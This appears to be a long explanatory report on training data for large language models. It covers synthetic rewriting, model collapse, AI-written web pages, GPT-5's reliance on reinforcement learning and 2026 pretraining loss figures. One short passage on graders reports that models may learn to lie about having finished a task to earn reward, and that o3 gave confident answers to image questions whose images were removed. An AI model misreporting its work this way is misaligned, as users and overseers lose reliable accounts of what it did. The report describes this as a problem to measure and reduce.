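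Text written by a stronger "teacher" model carries some of what that model learned from its own, larger training set. This is very useful to a company that is behind, but the company with the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. If rewriting worked mainly by passing on a teacher's knowledge, it would help the leading developers little.

The evidence on generator size suggests that rewriting works in some other way. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better training text than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. In *BeyondWeb*, the gains from using a larger generator levelled off at about 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues saw no consistent benefit beyond 1 billion, even when the model they trained on the rewrites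 had 6.2 billion parameters.

When a model writes training text, the variety of its output seems to matter more than the model's ability. Niklaus and colleagues asked models to write maths problems. Every output they examined from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Yet SmolLM2's output made better training text. Qwen 3's output was repetitive, with 7,619 of 10,000 outputs in a larger sample starting with the same word.

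### Does rewriting beat repetition?

DatologyAI compared several ways to reach 20 billion training tokens when good human text is scarce. Each row of the table represents a model with 1 billion parameters, scored on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of human text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion human tokens and 10 billion tokens of model-written continuations | 46.2% |
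| 20 billion tokens of human text, used once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion good human tokens and 10 billion from rewritten poorer pages | 48.6% |
| 10 billion good human tokens and 10 billion from rewriting the same pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rewriting the good pages worked much better than repeating them, and even better than training on twice as much human text. Continuations helped far less. The model that wrote the synthetic text had also learned from much more than 20 billion tokens, so its knowledge may have affected the result, as *BeyondWeb* acknowledges. DatologyAI, the company behind the paper, sells data curation, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

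Benchmarks may also overstate the benefit of rewriting, because most consist of questions and rewriting often turns ordinary prose into questions and answers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, avoided this problem by measuring loss on ordinary web text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens from DCLM, with no limit on compute. With the best number of epochs and strong weight decay, human text alone gave a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every page, all in the style of Wikipedia, lowered the loss to 3.41. Reaching that loss without rewrites would have taken 1.48 times as much human text.

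Combining everything derived from one page into a single long document, called a megadoc, worked better. One version joined all the rewrites together and put the original page at the end, which was worth having 1.64 times as much human text. The other split the page into pieces and had a model introduce each new piece with a short explanation of how it follows from the text so far, which was worth having 1.80 times as much.

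The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so part of the gain could be distillation. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think distillation isn't the whole explanation. The gains grew when they made the student model five times larger, even though this narrowed the gap between it and Llama. In earlier work by Kotha and others, the same Llama model got better at recalling facts by training on its own rewrites.

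They also tried text written without a source page by a model of the same size, trained on the same 200 million tokens. This text improved a single model but did not lower the limit that an ensemble of many models approaches, which was 3.32 with the text and 3.31 without it. Rewrites and megadocs lowered that limit by at least 0.12.

A full step beyond GPT-4 needs about 22 trillion distinct tokens if the developer trains on them four times. Gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times would reduce this to between 12 and 15 trillion, and Reflection AI had 13.7 trillion for Beam. But these gains took a lot of training. The best runs with joined-up rewrites processed about 320 tokens for each distinct human token, because human text made up only a tenth of the mixture and the model went through it 32 times. A compute-optimal full step on 12 trillion distinct tokens would process only seven tokens for each distinct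 one and would probably get just a fraction of the gain.

### How much of the mixture should be synthetic?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find the best proportion of synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers mixed English text from Common Crawl with clean rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites or newly written textbooks, and measured loss on Wikipedia and 14 other kinds of English text.

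Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But in the longer runs, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at only roughly 30%, because the finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%. The web text was also unfiltered, so a good filter might have provided some of the same speed-up.

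Niklaus and colleagues started from a stronger baseline and found that a much higher share of synthetic text worked best. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8. Every synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat it, and shares of 60% to 80% gave the best result, 16.8.

The choice of test probably explains much of this disagreement. Turning pages into tables and questions helped most on tests of reading comprehension and school knowledge. Models trained on the rewritten pages did slightly worse than the DCLM model on HellaSwag and on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish between better training text and text that merely resembles the benchmarks. Both groups agree that some human text should stay in the mixture. For example, a model trained only on tutorials scored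 12.3, compared with 14.3 when half of its text was ordinary web pages.

Rewriting can also turn pages that a filter would discard into useful training data. Niklaus and colleagues took pages with the lowest scores for educational value, rewrote them as tutorials and mixed them half and half with high-scoring pages. A model trained on this mix scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for one trained only on high-scoring pages and 8.8 for one trained only on the raw low-scoring pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where 84 billion tokens of mediocre text became 73 billion after rewriting. Models trained on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with.

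The amount of computing needed is manageable. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 hours of computing on H100 chips to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. At that speed, 82 trillion tokens would take 2.5 million hours, not much more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a generator with 70 billion parameters and needed 24 times as much computing to produce less text.

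It is less clear whether much larger models would also benefit. When Kang and colleagues increased model size while holding the amount of text constant, high shares of synthetic text became less attractive. In the Stanford experiments by Kim and colleagues, however, larger models gained more from synthetic text. The difference may be that Kim and colleagues had very little human text and trained on it many times, while Kang and colleagues had plenty. Leading developers are somewhere between these two cases, and their models are hundreds of times larger than any that either group tested.

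### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small model pretrained by Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for several generations.

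When each new generation of the model trained only on the previous generation's output, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with unrelated text. When every generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original articles, the model got only slightly worse.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a model writes a million documents with exactly the right frequencies. The chance that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about the village from this text. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a chain of models without any fresh data eventually loses all variety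 in this way. Their experiment may have exaggerated the speed of the loss, because the models generated text with beam search, which favours the most likely continuations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. Loss rose from generation to generation when they replaced the old text with the new, but stayed level or fell when they added the new text to all the earlier text. The larger training set explained only part of this difference, because loss still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old text with increasingly large synthetic datasets.

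They also proved a result for a simple linear model. If e is the error from fitting the first dataset, the error after n generations is:

replacing the data: e × n

adding to the data: at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow, because each new batch has a smaller effect than the last. The tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the data, and its effect on the squared error is only a hundredth.

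This reply has limits too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" text in the experiment, and the models being trained were tiny. In a similar test with images of faces, adding to the data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on real data alone.

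Accumulation is much closer to what developers do. Old copies of Common Crawl remain available, and developers add rewritten pages to human ones. They usually have the model restate a real page, and they filter its output. In the collapse experiments, the models continued real passages or made up new stories, and nobody filtered the results. However, a training run has a fixed budget, so synthetic text can take the place of human text even when the developer still has both.

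Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training at a more realistic scale. They saw no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but the textbooks raised loss on several kinds of text, much as the theory predicts. This fits the explanation about sources, because a rewritten page includes rare facts from the original, while a textbook generated from a keyword contains only what the generator retained from its training.

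### Machine-written pages on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally when they crawl the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

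Some parts of the web have much more of it than others:

| Pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the share at only 10% for English pages in July 2026. Both groups used the same detector, a program that recognises patterns typical of AI writing. But the Pew study counted only pages with significant signs of AI, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for pages that the detectors miss or wrongly flag. These figures are uncertain, since two careful studies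 differ by a factor of three.

The share is higher among new pages, at 35% in the Pew study for those published after ChatGPT's release. The search marketing firm Graphite looked only at newly published English articles and classified about half as mainly AI-generated. That share rose to 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports, but has hardly changed since early 2025. Graphite suspects that publishers lost interest because such articles do badly in search results.

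New crawls therefore add less human text than their size suggests. If a third to a half of new text comes from models and the total stock grows by the 7% a year that Villalobos and colleagues expected, human text grows by only about 4% a year. Older crawls are unaffected, so the problem is greatest for recent events, which those crawls don't cover.

Removing the machine-written pages is difficult and may not be necessary. Detectors make mistakes, and ordinary quality filters may even score these pages higher, since the examples of good text used to train DCLM's classifier were mainly GPT-4 answers. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes an attempt to find and remove synthetic text from training data. In its test, the synthetic text had not made the model less accurate, and the main danger was deleting too much good text.

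A developer still has much less control over these pages than over its own rewrites. It usually can't tell which model wrote them, what source material the model was given or whether anyone checked the facts. Some authors correct and select what they publish, which adds human knowledge, but others publish thousands of pages without reading them.

### What developers disclose

NVIDIA and Hugging Face publish their synthetic datasets and the instructions they used to make them. The companies with the strongest models reveal far less. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *GPT-5's Rough Takeoff, AI Video Blockbusters, India's Homegrown LLMs, Synthetic Data Generation* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on web content, licensed data, and human and generated input, but did not disclose the data or most of its methods. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, based on an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, adds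 that the company is turning to high-quality model-generated text, especially for code.

*BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen-2.5 among models whose developers have reported heavy use of rephrasing or clear gains from it. For GPT-5, OpenAI's general statement about generated input supports only the weaker claim that some of the training text was synthetic. OpenAI doesn't say there how much was synthetic, whether it was made by rewriting pages, or whether most of it went into pretraining or post-training.

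Patel and Han consider it obvious that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, but they leave open whether it can enlarge a training set without making models worse. The published experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and runs of up to 1 trillion tokens. Nobody has published a comparison of two leading models, one trained with synthetic text and one without, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 82 trillion tokens needed for a full step could be synthetic.

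## How was GPT-5 built without a full step in pretraining?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without using a hundred times GPT-4's compute to train it. The company had already tried to build a successor to GPT-4 mainly by scaling up pretraining, and it released the result six months earlier as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 relied more on reinforcement learning, which requires problems with checkable answers rather than more text.

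### Orion falls short

The planned successor to GPT-4 was code-named Orion. Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, and that both disappointed the researchers. A trial in mid-2023 went so slowly that a full run would have taken an extremely long time and cost far too much. The researchers also decided that they needed more varied, high-quality text, and that the public internet did not have enough of it. The web page *GPT-5* quotes much of the article.

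OpenAI's researchers began another large training run for Orion in May 2024. They discovered only after it started that their training data was less varied than they had thought, which could limit how much Orion learned. Smaller trials had not revealed the problem. OpenAI had already spent too much to start again, so the researchers looked for other data to add while the run continued.

Bloomberg reported in November 2024, in an article carried by NDTV, that Orion did badly on programming questions it had not seen in training, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. The Information reported the same month that improvement in the models underlying ChatGPT was slowing. According to The Decoder's summary, the gain from GPT-4 to Orion was much smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and OpenAI's researchers gave the shortage of good training data as one reason.

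Other companies had similar trouble. Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and cost should have allowed. A new version of Google's Gemini also fell short of expectations. The sources are unnamed, and they don't blame data alone. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) also mentions hardware failures and electricity shortages.

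### Reasoning models

By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI made o1 by taking a pretrained model and training it further on practice problems. *GPT-5* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had at one point considered calling this model GPT-5.

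In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a grader scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a weight:

weight = its score − the average score of all attempts at that problem

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive weight more likely and those in attempts with a negative weight less likely. If 4 of 64 attempts are right, the average score is 0.06, so each right attempt has a weight of 0.94 and each wrong one −0.06. If all 64 fail, or all succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and has to find harder ones as the model improves.

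Many tasks also need an environment, which is software the model can act in. For a programming task, the environment might be a working copy of a project, and the grader might be a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. A maths problem may need only the correct final answer to check the model's answer against.

Experts do much of the work of preparing such material. Hu and Tong report that o1 involved data and feedback from people with PhDs and from industry experts. Bloomberg found that companies were hiring people with graduate degrees to label data in their own subjects, which was slower and more expensive than collecting web pages. But far less expert data is needed. The human-made problems used for DeepSeek R1's reasoning training came to tens of millions of tokens. If 100,000 problems made up 50 million tokens, and an expert spent two hours on each at $100 an hour, the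 set would cost $20 million, though complicated environments would cost more.

Developers may also be able to reuse problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan et al., 2025) found that training repeatedly on good maths problems worked well when there were few of them. But supply still limits how fast this kind of training can grow. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months, and thinks the time needed to build environments is one reason it can't grow faster.

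With a bad grader, a model can learn the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that models may learn to lie about having finished a task, because that can earn a high score in training. OpenAI tested for this by removing the images from questions about images. Its earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

### What ten times more pretraining bought

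OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. It was a half step, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Nesov estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's, assuming three months of pretraining on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% of their top speed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with ten to fifteen times GPT-4's compute needs 26 to 32 trillion tokens.

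OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its standard chat model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
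| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the extra pretraining had helped. It was also far ahead of o3-mini on factual questions, where o3-mini did very badly. But o3-mini was far ahead on competition maths, even though GPT-4.5 is a much larger model. A small model can learn to reason through a maths problem, but it can't work out an obscure date that it never learned. Each model won one of the two programming tests, so reinforcement learning had not made o3-mini better at programming in general.

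OpenAI also used smaller models to produce some of GPT-4.5's training data, and says this made the model easier to steer and more natural in conversation. Those benefits suggest that the data was mainly for post-training and did not replace much web text. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the other sources as public data, data from partners and the company's own datasets.

In the GPT-4.5 team's April 2025 video, one member said that GPT models are very good at making use of data, but that "there's a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the team's estimate that language models are about 100,000 times less efficient than people at learning from data. The team expected progress to come from many small gains in data efficiency, "10% here, 20% there", according to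 Lockwood's extracts. Thirteen gains of 20%, or 25 gains of 10%, would compound to about a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

The team did not think pretraining had stopped working. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said GPT-4.5 showed that scaling had not reached its limits, The Decoder reported. A company would be expected to say this about a new product, but the model's scores do show a gain from extra pretraining.

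### How much compute did GPT-5 use?

GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice GPT-4.5's score, but gave no figure for training compute.

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. To show how a better model could take less compute, it supposed that GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and the developer could spend some of the savings on improving the model further.

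These sums are only an illustration. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million. It also based the tenfold saving on limited data, and the figure varies between benchmarks. Judging by the scores in the table, tenfold would be much too high for factual knowledge and perhaps too low for competition maths.

The text needed grows as the square root of pretraining compute, so cutting that compute tenfold reduces the text to about a third, for instance from 26 trillion tokens to 8 trillion. On tasks where Epoch AI's estimate holds, reasoning training therefore improved performance as much as half a GPT step in pretraining would have.

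The estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI believes developing GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments. It puts OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on reported projections of the company's spending.

Other companies also held back from large increases in training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Companies did train larger models, but these were not clearly better than smaller models with more post-training.

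### Why OpenAI didn't pretrain a larger model

Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cites cost, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns as reasons for the industry's change of direction. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

A shortage of data clearly affected Orion. The reports about missing code and insufficiently varied text match the GPT-4.5 team's later public statement that data had become the constraint for some kinds of material. But the total amount of text was probably not the problem, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens at around the same time. A shortage might explain why OpenAI didn't train a model larger than GPT-4.5, but it can't explain why GPT-5 was smaller, because OpenAI already had enough text to train GPT-4.5.

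Cost mattered for GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. OpenAI also said at its release that it might not keep offering the model to developers. The Wall Street Journal estimated the computing cost of a six-month training run at about half a billion dollars. However, Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs influenced GPT-5, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

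OpenAI was also short of time. Microsoft had expected the new model in mid-2024, and Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long, because every experiment has to run the model many times. This is plausible, but no OpenAI document confirms it.

The best-supported explanation is that an extra dollar improved models more when spent on post-training than on pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, the first costs an extra $4 million and the second $400 million. People in the industry made similar points. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, spoke in October 2024 of "a lot of low-hanging fruit", and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face told Kahn that companies could improve reasoning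 models considerably without training GPT-5.

This explanation depends partly on the shortage of good text, which lowers the return on pretraining. But even with unlimited text, a company would probably have chosen the option that cost a hundredth as much.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The Skeptic in Patel's 2023 debate said that reinforcement learning had only brought out or suppressed abilities that models already had. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after the training. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

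pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts (its pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Training that raises pass@1 to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the model could already produce the solution. If the training had added a new ability, the trained model should also solve problems that the original failed in every attempt.

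Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Training had made successful lines of reasoning more common but the models' reasoning less varied, so they missed some solutions that the originals occasionally found. In contrast, learning from a stronger model's output did extend what a model could solve.

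Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA objected in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments stopped training too early and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and following instructions. After training, it solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were greatest where the original model was weak. On some maths tests, where it was already strong, pass@k stayed the same or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

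The Skeptic was therefore right about much of the early reinforcement learning, but wrong to treat it as a general limit. The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because someone who can't check 256 answers can't use a model that is right once in 256 attempts. For that person, raising the rate to 60% adds a new ability.

Weights & Biases reports that when the GPT-4.5 team taught a model to reason better in one field, the improvement did not reliably carry over to others, while better pretraining helped in all of them. Kahn noted in February 2025 that reasoning models were not much better than GPT-4 at writing or summarising. Both tasks are difficult to grade automatically, and ordinary text is harder to replace as training data for them.

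### How far can it scale?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales very poorly. He started from two charts of competition maths scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more for answering each problem raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

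Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that a full GPT step, a hundredfold increase in training compute, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking time. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many for the same gain. Matching a full GPT step would therefore take six, or a millionfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning.

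Early reinforcement learning could still be scaled up with little extra compute because it started so small. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, and the second by 82%. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

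A plausible reason for the inefficiency is that a model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord also pointed out that much of the benefit of reasoning models comes from longer answers, which cost more to generate each time.

Critics replied that OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the compute axis and that xAI's has no numbers at all, so the slopes are rough estimates. The charts also cover only one kind of test and the methods of one period. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) found that the level at which performance stops improving depends on the training method, and that with a good method, performance improves predictably as compute grows. A better method could therefore change the slope Ord measured, although it might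 not remove the ceiling.

The evidence from GPT-5 is mixed. OpenAI says it outperformed o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer tokens, so the improvement did not come just from longer answers. But Ord read a similar comparison as a threefold saving in tokens for about ten times more reinforcement learning, which is the rate expected from the o1 charts.

Ord and Epoch AI agree that developers could not keep scaling up post-training cheaply for long. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at a reasonable price. Epoch AI thought that post-training could keep growing at its 2025 rate for little more than a year, because tripling it would soon mean tripling the whole training budget. It therefore expected the model after GPT-5 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good pretraining text or of environments for reinforcement learning.

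## What do the loss figures published in 2026 show about a data limit?

For more than a year after GPT-5 came out, the leading companies published almost nothing about pretraining, so outsiders could not check whether a shortage of text was holding it back. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits to development based partly on loss, while Kaplan preferred limits that also use tests of the finished models. Both sets of figures show loss falling faster in 2026 than before, although some forecasts had expected text to run short by then.

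### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured every model on the same snapshot of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI says it relies on this measure more than any other to judge its pretraining.

The table combines Pachocki's rounded values with more exact ones from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The entries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are based on comparisons by thezvi and by Suleyman of Microsoft. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

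| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 0.82 | – |
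| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

In terms of perplexity, this is a fall from 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period, including GPT-5, came almost entirely from post-training, except for GPT-4.5. This is weak evidence of a data shortage, because OpenAI had put little extra compute into pretraining the models it released. Their loss would have stayed about the same even with unlimited text.

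GPT-4.5 is more informative because it had ten to fifteen times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, ten times more compute, with a matching increase in training text, removes about a third of the loss above the floor. The floor for OpenAI's test text can't be much above 0.732, since one model has reached that loss. GPT-4's loss was therefore at least 0.18 above the floor, and GPT-4.5's should have been at least 0.06 lower than GPT-4's, but it was only about 0.034 lower.

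This shortfall is consistent with reports that OpenAI had too little code for Orion and that its text was less varied than planned. Of the available evidence, it comes closest to showing a data limit. But the formula comes from experiments on web text, and loss on code may change differently with scale.

A new tokenizer could also explain some of it. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. The same total error is then spread over fewer tokens, so the loss per token rises from 0.86 to 0.905 even though the model's predictions are no worse. If something like this happened, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows.

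### How sharp was the fall in 2026?

Cotra and Denain (2026) work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is imprecise because only a few models came after the break. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of their fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on that model.

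Scaling laws predict the opposite, because steady growth in compute and text brings smaller and smaller gains. If the loss starts 0.30 above its floor, three successive tenfold increases in compute would lower it by 0.10, then 0.07, then 0.04. A shortage of text would make the gains shrink even sooner. So steady growth can't explain what happened in 2026. OpenAI must have scaled up much faster than before, improved its methods or its training text, or measured something that changed for another reason.

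### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast?

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI automating the work. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), a LessWrong user, gives a more detailed account along the same lines in *gw's Shortform*. It starts from the widely held view that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to the time of the bend that METR found. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used the computing power that had built up for several larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra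 would leave enough time for such runs, since outsiders estimate that the largest take three to four months each.

gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits the dates well and requires nothing unusual. It also means that much of the fall was a backlog clearing, which a company can do only once.

Larger runs need more text, so if most of the improvement came from the extra computing power, OpenAI must have found or made that text. Better methods can lower loss with the text a company already has. OpenAI did not publish the training compute or the number of tokens behind any point on its chart, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from computing power and how much from better methods. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who writes textbooks on building language models, reads the chart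 as confirmation that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work, such as finding out how much code to put in the training mixture. OpenAI measured loss on code, so if it raised the share of code in its training text, the loss would fall even if the models got no better at predicting history books. Code is also among the easiest kinds of training text to generate and check automatically. A test on code therefore favours the optimists about data. OpenAI concedes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from so little code that their loss on it would be a poor measure of their general ability.

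Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that the test set is small. A small test set makes each figure less precise, but OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall from about 0.9 to 0.73 over several models.

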